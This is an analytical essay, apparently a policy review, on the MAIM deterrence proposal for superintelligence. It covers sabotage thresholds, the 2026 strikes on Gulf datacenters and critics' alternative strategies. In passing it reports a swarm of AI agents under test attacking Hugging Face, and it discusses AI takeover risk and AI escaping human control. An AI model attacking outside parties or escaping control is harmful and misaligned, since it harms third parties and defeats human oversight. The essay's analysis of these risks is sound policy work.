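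Open advocacy can also backfire. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet nuclear test, US Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The Truman administration disowned his speech, and days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for similar remarks. Officials who might have left the question open had to reject preventive war in public. One LessWrong reader recalled that the mathematician and game theorist John von Neumann had wanted the United States to strike the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, but did not know of these later calls for preventive war.

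A simple calculation with invented numbers helps show where a change in legitimacy would matter most. Suppose a rival's superintelligence, if dangerous, would do a government 100 units of harm, and an attack would certainly stop the project. The attack would harm the government through retaliation and the disapproval of allies and voters. The government should attack if the probability that the project is dangerous is greater than the sum of these two harms divided by 100.

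| Type of attack | Cost of retaliation | Cost of disapproval | Chance of danger needed | Chance needed if disapproval halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 2 | 8 | 10% | 6% |
| Missile strike | 50 | 20 | 70% | 60% |

Halving the disapproval lowers the threshold for a covert cyberattack by two fifths, but for a missile strike by only a seventh. In the earlier monitoring example, where about 30% of alarms were correct, this government would respond to an alarm with a cyberattack and not with missiles, whether or not the norm had changed. The new norm would mainly make it more willing to sabotage projects on weaker evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues might not object much, since they prefer states to stay on the low rungs of the escalation ladder. But a government that acts on a 6% chance of danger would be wrong 94% of the time, and some of those it wrongly attacked would retaliate.

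Any government could also use a looser rule. When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he cited Article 51 and complained in the same speech that the United States had invaded Iraq without legal grounds. Few governments believed his claim of self-defence. If it became normal to treat a rival's technology project as aggression, a government that wanted to attack for other reasons would have a more plausible excuse, particularly because outsiders would struggle to check what an AI project had been doing.

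### Attacks on datacenters in 2026

Iran attacked datacenters a year after the paper appeared. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that Iranian drones or missiles had hit three Amazon sites, disrupting banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. These are thought to be the first deliberate air attacks on datacenters in a conflict. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, but nobody has established whether the strikes affected it.

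Egypt Independent (2026) counted at least five datacenters in the Gulf region that Iran and the United States had hit, including one of Iran's own. These attacks will make it harder for Washington to argue that datacenters should be off limits.

Kutuzov connected these attacks to MAIM, noting that Hendrycks and colleagues had optimistically thought physical strikes unlikely and that Iranian drones hit Amazon's buildings almost exactly a year later. His article offers no evidence that the paper influenced anyone in Tehran. He also doubted that the American or Israeli military would run its combat AI on commercial servers in Arab countries, and thought Iran might be using the claim that they did as propaganda.

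Soliman (2026), *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, makes the strikes look a little more like a maiming attack. It argues that Iran meant to create hesitation about the United Arab Emirates' plans for AI infrastructure, but failed. Even on this reading, Iran was trying to frighten investors during a war it was already fighting. In wartime, armies may lawfully attack civilian buildings that make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and a commercial datacenter might qualify. MAIM would need governments to accept such an attack in peacetime, against a project that might be dangerous later.

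The strikes could still make that easier to accept, because a government considering one can now point to examples. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, called them "a harbinger of what's to come" and did not expect them to stay in the Middle East. But others concluded that the buildings should be defended. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, suggested that datacenters in the region might need missile defence. If governments elsewhere reach the same conclusion, the attacks will also have made hardening more normal, and MAIM depends on states choosing not to harden their projects against one another.

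## Why do the authors call deterrence the best option?

Hendrycks and Khoja ended their September 2025 essay by calling MAIM "our best option to maintain stability." That could be true even if most of the objections to MAIM are right, because it depends largely on what they compare MAIM with. Governments might sometimes misread the evidence or be tempted to strike too early, but MAIM might still be safer than what would happen without it.

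Hendrycks and Khoja compare deterrence with an unmanaged race, in which they expect governments to attempt sabotage with or without MAIM. They write that Russia would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful use. They call this default "unstructured preemption", in which each government decides alone, and probably in secret, when a rival's project has become intolerable and how hard to hit it.

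Their measures are meant to make this more predictable. The escalation ladder, inspections and talks about red lines would each give a government information it would otherwise have to guess. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a minimal version of MAIM can begin without a treaty and that more stable versions would add verification and enforcement.

They also see deterrence as a route to cooperation. States won't hurry to let inspectors into their datacenters without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage would give them one. Wary rivals would also refuse to halt development voluntarily unless they could detect a violation and stop it. A state that can disable a datacenter can do both. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could push reluctant states into agreements that benefit everyone.

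### The strategies they rejected

Hendrycks and colleagues argued against three other strategies in the original paper. The hands-off approach would put no requirements on AI developers and no controls on chip sales. They did not consider it a serious national security strategy because it would help rivals and terrorists get dangerous AI. They thought a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and because each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. They expected rivals to sabotage a national project that sought a monopoly. In his interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks called deterrence "a very clear improvement" on the monopoly strategy, which he regarded as the leading one until then.

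Their case against the monopoly is the strongest of the three, since it depends only on rivals noticing the project and being frightened by it. Their case against a moratorium addresses only a voluntary one. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June 2026, calls for an international prohibition, arguing that no known technique would let humans control AI much smarter than themselves. A ban with inspections and penalties would not be voluntary. It would be rather like the stable version of MAIM, except that governments would agree on the rules before anyone threatened to enforce them by sabotage.

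### Is an unmanaged race the right comparison?

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the alternative to MAIM is not peace and calm. In an unmanaged race, governments might sabotage each other recklessly, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear. But governments might also race without much sabotage, either because they don't take superintelligence seriously or because they fear retaliation. In that case, a declared policy of sabotage could create a new danger.

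As an invented example, suppose the chance of a major war is 30% if governments are going to sabotage each other anyway and 5% if they aren't, and that adopting MAIM would make it 15% in either case. MAIM would then lower the risk of war only if the chance that governments would sabotage each other anyway is more than 40%. Delaney's first two premises imply about a 42% chance that China would sabotage American AI effectively, so MAIM would barely lower the risk. If the risk under MAIM were 10% instead, the threshold would fall to 20%, and the case for MAIM would be much easier to make.

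This comparison covers only the risk of war. MAIM's supporters would add that it might prevent someone from losing control of a superintelligence, which could justify accepting a somewhat higher risk of war. Still, the comparison is easy for Hendrycks and Khoja because they claim that "escalation is unavoidable," and the evidence about Beijing supports much less confidence than that.

The other possible baseline is cooperation without threats, which looked remote when they wrote. In March 2025 Hendrycks assumed that companies would not halt voluntarily, because competition largely determines their behavior. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run three of the leading American developers, all called for a slowdown in September 2026. Amodei's two main reasons, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety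 discussion*, were that a swarm of AI agents OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that AI might soon improve itself without human help.

Amodei's second reason is close to the proposal's main red line, and he presented it as a danger in itself, not as something that might provoke Beijing. This counts against the idea that only fear of sabotage can make people slow down. But company leaders aren't governments, and their agreement doesn't bind China. Noahpinion's essay argues that China would have to be alarmed too. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2026), describes an arms race that neither country is willing to slow, which is roughly the baseline Hendrycks and Khoja assumed.

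### Do the stabilising measures need the threat?

Some of the measures make no sense without sabotage. An escalation ladder is useful only if states are considering attacks, and advice against hardening datacenters is strange unless leaving them exposed serves a purpose. But without threatening each other, governments could still discuss dangerous kinds of AI research, open an emergency line or let inspectors check large datacenters, if they had another reason to do so.

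The obvious possible reason is fear of losing control of AI. Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, gives this reason for much the same measures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast as they could. He wants them to slow down now, and recommends transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination so that they can stop later if they have to.

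Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument for deterrence concerns enforcement. Two governments that both fear superintelligence may still suspect each other of cheating on an agreement to pause research. Without sabotage, each could punish a cheater by cutting off its chips or by resuming its own research. Resuming research would be a weak punishment during an intelligence recursion. If the cheater's research runs at ten times the normal speed and its rival notices after two months, the cheater has already made twenty months of ordinary progress, and the rival could not catch up by resuming at normal speed. Sabotage might close the gap, so there is a good case for keeping it in reserve to back up an agreement.

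They give the threat a larger role than that, because they want it to come first and produce the agreement. But inspections also help an attacker, because an inspector who learns which building houses the most dangerous project has found the best target. A state that expects sabotage therefore has reasons both to accept inspections and to refuse them. AI-assisted inspection would reveal less, but the state would still have to believe that its rival was learning nothing more than it was supposed to.

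### Have threats led to inspections before?

Hendrycks and colleagues offer two Cold War precedents, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and Open Skies. The ABM Treaty, which limited the superpowers' missile defences, supports their advice on hardening. It lasted thirty years before the United States withdrew. But each side monitored the other with its own satellites, without inspectors, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

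Open Skies is a poor precedent for persuading a hostile rival to accept transparency. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1955, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed it as a way of spying. Governments signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War had ended.

The clearest cases of threats leading to inspections involve much weaker states:

| Case | Pressure | Inspections | What happened next |
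|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States considered bombing a nuclear site and sought sanctions | North Korea froze its plutonium programme under monitoring, in return for fuel and promised reactors | The deal collapsed in 2002–2003 |
| Iraq, 2002 | The United States threatened to invade | Iraq readmitted UN inspectors, who found no banned stockpiles | The United States invaded anyway |
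| Syria, 2013 | The United States threatened air strikes | Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons under inspection | Investigators later found that it had used chemical weapons again |
| Iran, 2025 | The United States and Israel bombed nuclear sites | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors within two weeks | Open war followed in 2026 |

So threats can win access for inspectors, at least for a while. Iraq is the most worrying case for MAIM, because it let inspectors in and the United States attacked it anyway. Governments that remember this may doubt that opening their datacenters would protect them. In Iran, the comparison that Hendrycks and Khoja chose, outsiders could see less after the attack. Defenders of their argument could reply that bombing is near the top of the escalation ladder, and that a threat nobody has to carry out may work better.

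Inspections took much longer between the superpowers. The Soviet Union resisted regular visits to its missile sites for decades and accepted them in 1987, in a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Supporters of a hard line credit the missiles that NATO had placed in Western Europe four years earlier. That pressure may have helped, but the Soviets first responded by walking out of the talks, and the breakthrough came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and wanted better relations. The treaty also covered weapons that both sides already had. No great power has got inspectors into an equal's unfinished project by threatening to sabotage it, so the most important step on the path to cooperation is still a conjecture.

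### What the three authors have said since

Hendrycks has done most of the public defending. He told Frazier and colleagues in March 2025 that he put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at around 50%, down from about 80% some years earlier, and was glad there was "more of a strategy now". He thought most of the reduction in risk would come from how the United States, China and Russia dealt with one another, and that Congress would not be the bottleneck. He expected rivalry to continue in robotics, chips and drones, where he saw no need for sabotage. On a podcast that The Washington Times (2025) reported on the next day, he again drew the parallel with Cold War deterrence, nonproliferation and containment.

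The September essay narrowed some of this. Its list of measures leaves out building datacenters far from cities, one of the original paper's more distinctive ideas. Its advice on hardening covers only protection that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. In its reply to the equal-cost objection, it also sets a lower standard of success. When Khoja shared the essay he wrote with Hendrycks, he added a note saying that it perhaps made the case for deterrence better than the original paper, which he did not help write.

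A year later, Hendrycks wrote about a different danger in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). The essay warns that many people who shape AI at the leading companies lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. It says they might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of vast numbers of happy AIs. The essay calls this an insider threat and doesn't mention MAIM or deterrence between states.

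This seems to conflict with what he said in 2025, when he compared interest in the personalities of AI company leaders to celebrity gossip because competition left them so little freedom to act. Both views can be true if competition sets the pace of development while staff still influence the AI's values. But the new essay also presents automated AI research as an opportunity for the US government, which could step in once companies depend less on individual researchers and keep utilitarian employees from steering the technology. Under MAIM, rivals would be most alarmed when research is highly automated. If the US government took charge then, Beijing might well see it as the start of the national project that Hendrycks had warned against. The essay doesn't discuss how other countries would react.

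Soon after the paper came out, Schmidt repeated its reasoning about sabotage in a spring 2025 TED talk. He said a country a few months behind might first try to steal the leader's code, then tamper with its model, and finally consider bombing its datacenter. That August, he and Selina Xu argued in a New York Times essay that Silicon Valley had become too fixated on superhuman AI while China focused on using existing AI. This doesn't contradict MAIM, but if China isn't trying to build superintelligence, the threat of sabotage would mainly restrain the United States.

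Wang's position changed the most. In June 2025, three months after the paper, Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI and hired him to lead its AI development, in a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The next month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly.

The paper's proposal allows commercial AI development, so Wang could consistently run a lab and believe that rivals should deter one another from the final step. But a foreign intelligence service would have to distinguish commercial development from that step, and a lab that has superintelligence in its name and reports self-improving AI would be among those it watched most closely. Hendrycks's remarks in 2025 suggest one way to interpret Wang's move. If competition largely determines what companies do, it matters little that the head of one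 of them once helped write a warning about the race, and any restraint would have to come from governments.

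## What did deterrence scholars propose instead?

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their AI projects open to sabotage by other great powers. Most deterrence scholars who looked for an alternative wanted to protect those projects instead. Several of them worked at RAND, which had published the first detailed critique of MAIM. They accepted that fear of a rival's AI could lead to a preventive attack, but wanted states to feel less need for one.

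### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington could make this official doctrine, and use its own AI with enough restraint that others had less reason to fear it.
- The United States would learn as much as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere. It would also get better at spotting AI accidents and misuse, and at tracing attacks to their source.
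- It would keep investing in AI, and in putting AI to use, so that it never fell decisively behind.
- It would prepare for things to go wrong, by hiding, dispersing, hardening and defending its AI infrastructure, and by improving cybersecurity and disaster recovery across society.

Mazarr makes resilience central to deterrence, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise the threat of sabotage. A country that expects to survive an attack and retaliate has less reason to strike first, and its rival has less to gain by attacking it. He thinks this resilience kept the nuclear peace, and he wants the United States to have many ways to retaliate against anyone who attacks its AI industry.

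Mazarr admits the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to do much alone. A promise not to sabotage would also be easy to break in secret. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. Chinese hacking of American companies seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Mazarr sees the promises as a base for further steps to build trust, starting with dangers both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

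The proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues had compared a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Mazarr instead expects many small steps, with AI becoming very powerful in some fields long before others. Even a brilliant discovery has to be validated, and a new product has to be manufactured, so a laboratory breakthrough could take years to produce a practical advantage. He expects more trouble from a series of smaller dangers, such as a terrorist's pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Attacking another country's datacenters would do little about most of these.

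This is the main disagreement with MAIM's supporters. In the earlier example, a country gained five years' worth of ordinary research by beginning an intelligence recursion six months before its rival. Mazarr could accept that and still deny that the country would dominate, because factories and armies don't speed up tenfold when research does. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that superintelligence would find ways around such delays. Mazarr says that a single, profound threshold could change his assessment, and that leaders might act rashly if they merely expected one. He thinks neither government believed one was coming when he wrote.

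Two elements of his proposal also conflict. If both countries followed his advice, each would try to learn more about the other's AI projects while hiding its own. Washington could disclose its policy while hiding its buildings, but a frightened rival most wants to see the buildings.

The advice to keep up is safer if both governments aim only to stay close to each other. Both can be within six months of the other, but if each insists on being six months ahead, they are in a race. Mazarr reports that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there.

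### Riding out the transition

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating, instead of launching missiles on a warning that may be false. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply lessons from nuclear strategy to AI. They want the United States to avoid disaster however the transition to AGI unfolds, and to keep as many options as possible afterwards. Their strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it.

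The alternative is mainly for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacks on it achieve less, and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they change. If China used AI to find U.S. submarines, for example, the United States might deploy decoys or rely more on its other nuclear forces.

Under Rideout, a government can watch for particular weapons and respond to those, whereas MAIM requires it to judge when a rival's research has become intolerable, and to do so early enough to stop it. New weapons usually need testing, manufacturing and training, which give outsiders more to observe than a research project does. A state that can absorb a surprise also has more time to check an alarm before acting on it.

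Rideout's proposal requires less of Beijing than Mazarr's, since the United States could strengthen its own datacenters without an agreement. However, an unsigned blog review of the full paper, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), argues that Beijing might see the same measures as preparation for an attempt to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly claim that rivals could see hardening as a drastic escalation. A government preparing to race would also want to protect its projects first, so protection alone can't show that its intentions are peaceful.

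The review's strongest objection is that resilience may be useless against AI that improves itself very quickly. If a rival produces new weapons faster than the United States can produce countermeasures, resilience would only postpone defeat. If a countermeasure takes twelve months to field and a rival's new weapon appears every eighteen, the defender can keep up. If a new weapon appears every three months, four arrive before the first countermeasure is ready, and working on several countermeasures at once helps only if there are enough engineers and factories. Mazarr doubts that weapons would arrive so fast, because the rival needs factories too.

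Spare datacenters and tighter security also use money and engineers that could otherwise go into AI development. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to spend them anyway. He describes AI competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages that harm well could gain an advantage that has little to do with who builds the most advanced model.

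### Three ways to discourage an attack

Mueller had already compared ways of preventing attacks on AI projects in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a September 2025 collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House. Its five papers often disagree, and little of the collection directly concerns MAIM, though Mueller and the political scientist James Fearon each cite *Superintelligence Strategy* in a footnote.

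Mueller writes that the AI race can cause a war only if leaders have a motive to use force and then decide that using it is a good idea. Most discussion concerns the motive, so he concentrates on the decision. A state can try to influence a rival's decision by protecting its own projects, threatening retaliation, or making peace more attractive.

Defenders have to protect chip factories, power supplies, software and researchers, among other things, while an attacker can choose whatever they have left exposed. Mueller also notes that a low chance of success deters attackers only if trying is expensive. If stopping a rival's project is worth 100 times what a cyberattack costs, the attack is worth trying at any chance of success above 1%. Better cybersecurity might therefore defeat most cyberattacks without discouraging governments from launching them.

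Threats of retaliation avoid some of that expense. But threatening the attacker's AI projects may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own weaker programme to damage the leader's. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook for a queen. The defender would then have to threaten something else, which is less believable when the original attack was small. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, so Mueller considers the ability to trace covert attacks clearly worth having.

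His third approach is reassurance, and here he cites *Superintelligence Strategy*. He lists sharing technology, increasing transparency and deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure vulnerable as possible ways to reassure a rival. Vulnerability is reassuring only if the rival thinks it could do enough damage to keep the other side from cheating. He doubts this would be easy to arrange because the American industry is large, has many duplicate parts and mostly belongs to private companies. He also thinks a state can't maximize both protection and vulnerability.

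The same objection partly applies to his own advice, which is to reduce obvious vulnerabilities, talk to China about shared risks, and avoid exaggerating what AGI could do militarily. These measures are more compatible than protection and deliberate exposure, but reducing vulnerabilities could still alarm Beijing if it already expected an American bid for dominance.

The advice about exaggeration is awkward for MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to accept sabotage once they understand how dangerous a rival's superintelligence would be. By Mueller's reasoning, spreading that belief could itself cause the attacks, whether or not it was true. If it is true, though, keeping quiet would only leave governments unprepared. Mueller also points out that companies have strong reasons to promise investors spectacular results, and that the US government has much less influence on the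 discussion than they do.

Mueller allows that China may have no interest in attacking. China could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what they learned, and try to make better use of it. An attack would then damage something China wanted to copy.

### Would a lead be worth a preventive attack?

Fearon thinks governments have much less reason to fear losing the race than MAIM's proponents assume, because a country with AGI would still risk nuclear retaliation. He gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Even a country that became enormously richer through AGI could not safely conquer China or the United States.

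The leader would need either a nearly perfect first strike or a nearly perfect defence to escape retaliation. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same moment, in thousands of uncertain steps that could not be realistically rehearsed. The other side could make this harder by using decoys or choosing routes at random. Fearon relays a suggestion that if sensors made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A nearly perfect defence would also have to stop weapons that didn't arrive by missile, such as small bombs smuggled in beforehand.

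These are good answers to Hendrycks's example of sensors that locate submarines, as long as the weaker state notices the danger in time. Fearon accepts that the measures needed to restore deterrence could be costly and dangerous, and that AGI could help a state seize less important territory or overwhelm a country without nuclear weapons. Those uses of AGI might be reason enough for American allies to worry, but they are a weaker reason to bomb a datacenter in China.

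His argument covers only part of the case for MAIM, because he assumes that people remain in charge and says he has no considered view on the danger of AI systems with their own aims. China's nuclear weapons would deter an American government that hoped to survive, but they might not deter an AI that nobody controlled.

Fearon also describes how nuclear powers bargain in a crisis, which helps show what might happen after a maiming attack. Before nuclear weapons, an intense conflict was like a wrestling match that the stronger side could win. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

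Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm to either country. China thinks an American superintelligence would do it 100 units of harm, while pausing the project would do the United States 30. China should accept up to a 10% risk of war to stop the project, and the United States only up to 3% to continue it, so Washington should back down first. But if American leaders thought that pausing would let China win, they might also put their loss at 100. Both countries would then accept more risk than either had planned, and neither could be sure where the other would stop.

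This partly supports MAIM, because a state that fears for its survival can make a credible threat against a stronger one. It also shows that the crisis could be most dangerous when both governments believe what Hendrycks and colleagues say about superintelligence.

### Faster but more open?

Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, would prefer a faster race to AGI in which countries could see one another's progress. MAIM's supporters hope to buy time with a slow, supervised advance, but Kreps argues in the same collection that a long approach may be the most dangerous period, because governments can't tell what their rivals have built or how they would react. She thinks AGI, once built, could help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a military exercise, and so avoid escalation caused by misunderstanding.

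Kreps is right that delay is dangerous if it merely prolongs uncertainty. But her proposal needs companies and governments to reveal test results, the scale of their training runs or other signs of progress, so a country in the lead would give up some of its secrets just as they became most valuable. She concedes that a state that opened up could fall behind one that didn't. The same transparency would also make a slow advance safer, so her argument supports openness more clearly than speed.

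Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes the opposite view of speed in Kreps and colleagues' collection. He expects fierce competition to make companies and governments neglect safety, and thinks a change in the balance of power within weeks or months would leave little time for diplomacy. Brundage and Kreps's different timelines help to explain their disagreement. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Her preference for speed might be less attractive if AGI were two years away.

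### Can states limit what they can't inspect?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, are more pessimistic about inspections than Hendrycks and Khoja. They say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and it is used in so much of the economy. An inspector who saw enough to verify a limit on AI models would probably also see valuable commercial and military secrets. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, could visit a power station without learning much about a country's other weapons.

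They would instead keep military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Governments have separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the two superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos and launched the rockets from above ground. Military AI could carry digital watermarks for inspectors to check, or run on separate hardware.

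Vaynman and Volpe propose that a small group of leading countries and companies, an "AI cartel", agree on these rules. Members would share advanced military AI only with those who complied. Companies might join because governments are important customers, or because being left out would cost them more than following the rules. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

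This could calm a race by making military build-ups easier to see, so governments would have less reason to assume the worst about every commercial datacenter. It would do little to stop an intelligence recursion, the project MAIM is mainly meant to deter, because a company could run one in an ordinary civilian datacenter and the result might be dangerous before anyone had put it into a weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe recognise a similar limit. Their cartel works only if a member that cheats can't gain much and can't keep its advantage secret for long. They assume that the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. If that assumption failed, the temptation to cheat could be too strong for any agreement to hold.

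Brundage thinks outsiders could verify more than this, because the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips and only a few companies can make them. A country could explain how it was using most of its computing power, leaving only a small amount of "dark compute" unaccounted for. If it had a million chips and inspectors confirmed how 950,000 were being used, they would still need to know whether the other 50,000 could do anything dangerous. That question would get harder to answer as algorithms improved, because the same chips could do more.

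He would enforce agreed safety standards by cutting off access to new chips, imposing trade sanctions or switching off chips remotely. In extreme cases, a coalition could threaten military action. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive attack because the coalition would be enforcing standards that everyone knew in advance. His proposal is the closest to MAIM in the collection, but its threats would enforce an existing agreement, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat to help produce one.

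### What if a rival races anyway?

A promise of restraint or a place in a cartel may not satisfy a government that thinks it can win everything. The strategies then call for very different responses:

| Strategy | What a state does if its rival races | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Sabotages the project, starting with mild measures | The sabotage fails, or leads to war |
| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Keeps up, and relies on resilience and its ability to retaliate | The rival makes a sudden leap |
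| Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout | Protects its AI industry and counters the rival's new weapons | The weapons arrive faster than the countermeasures |
| The AI cartel in Kreps and colleagues | Excludes the rival from technology and markets | The rival expects to win without them |

Only MAIM tries to stop the rival by force. Whether to stop a project or endure its results depends mostly on how decisive a lead would be.

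An example with invented numbers illustrates how the choice between sabotage and riding out the race depends on resilience. Suppose domination by a rival would do a state 100 units of harm, and a major war would do it 200. If the state rides out the race, its resilience fails with probability q and the rival dominates it. Sabotage carries a 10% risk of war and fails 30% of the time, in which case the state still faces probability q of domination. The expected harm is then 100q from riding out the race and 20 + 30q from sabotage.

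| Chance that the rival dominates if nobody stops it (q) | Cost of riding it out | Cost of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 21.5 |
| 29% | About 29 | About 29 |
| 60% | 60 | 38 |

If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, q is probably small and the state should accept the race rather than sabotage its rival. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about superintelligence, q may be well over 29%, and sabotage looks better despite the risk of war. The calculation could also include the chance that a rival loses control of its AI, which would raise q even though no one would win. Resilience would help with the smaller accidents Mazarr expects, but it is hard to see what preparation would protect a country from a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

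Hendrycks and Khoja published their reply to critics before Mazarr's essay and the Rideout paper, so it doesn't answer either directly. They have argued that recursion could make a short lead permanent and that Russia would not trust American promises. Based on those arguments, they would probably say that Mazarr's strategy offers no way to stop a state that has decided to ignore it.

That is a fair criticism, but a government can keep some ability to sabotage without adopting MAIM. The United States and China will go on spying and preparing cyberattacks. The question is whether they should also make sabotage their declared policy and leave their own projects vulnerable to it.

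*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers some support for the view that restraint won't happen by itself. Root models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. They would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the chance to strike first makes their incentives worse. Cooperation can become possible when the model includes accumulating shared dangers, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals.

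Root's result counts against relying on a bare promise not to attack, but it also gives MAIM little support. In the basic model, sabotage is an outcome both players would like to escape, whereas MAIM relies on the expectation of sabotage to make states hold back. Whether real governments face those incentives depends on the payoffs, which nobody can measure.

Resilience is hard to combine with a threat of sabotage. If both countries harden their projects and the chance that sabotage fails rises from 30% to 70%, the expected loss from sabotage in the invented example becomes 20 + 70q. Sabotage is then the better choice only if q is above about 67%. A government that tries Rideout first and later changes its mind may therefore find its rival too well protected to stop without missiles. One that keeps its projects exposed so that MAIM can work would have much less protection during the transition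 if the threat failed.

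## Where did the proposal surface in government and policy discussion?

No government appears to have adopted or endorsed MAIM. Web searches of congressional testimony, British parliamentary evidence and the publications of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found no use of the term. Such searches can miss a passing mention in a long transcript, so an official may have raised the idea. Two of the paper's three authors testified to Congress a month after they published it, and neither mentioned MAIM in his opening statement.

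Think tanks have given the proposal much more attention than governments have. Some government measures look like parts of it, but the officials behind them usually gave other reasons.

| Kind of trace | What it would show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| An official record names MAIM or the paper | Someone put the idea before officials | None known |
| Work written for officials names it | Officials may have read about it | Rehman and colleagues' commentary for RAND; footnotes in Kreps and colleagues; Delaney's review |
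| A policy resembles part of it | Very little by itself | Tracking AI chips; talks with China about superintelligence |

### What official policy said about racing and hardening

The best-documented connection is that Hendrycks and colleagues set out to argue against the Commission's November 2024 recommendation of a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The Commission was still explaining the idea in February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed its vice chair, Randall Schriver, and another member, Michael Kuiken. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) noted that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project" in the same month as the paper. The paper therefore contradicted a cabinet member as well as an advisory body.

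The Manhattan Project comparison remained in use after the paper criticized it. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories' data and computers to speed up science with AI, and his order compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The paper had warned about a project to build superintelligence, which the Genesis Mission is not, though that difference might not reassure a worried foreign government.

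The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission shifted its attention towards Chinese industry. Its March 2026 research paper, *Two Loops*, still refers readers to the 2024 definition of AGI, but the paper's concern is that Chinese firms can use freely available models in factories and collect industrial data from them without needing the best chips. *Two Loops* warns that even successful controls on computing power for training might not stop China from building an advantage this way.

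That reasoning would apply to sabotage too, since an attack on a few large datacenters would do little to stop the use of AI in thousands of factories. Supporters of MAIM could reply that they never meant to stop ordinary industrial use. But the Commission's paper suggests that the project MAIM threatens may not be the one that matters most to China's position.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new standards for high-security datacenters, so that those handling sensitive government data could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, advise against protecting AI projects to that standard. The two positions are compatible if the protected datacenters only run already trained models for military and intelligence agencies, but a rival could not easily confirm that from outside.

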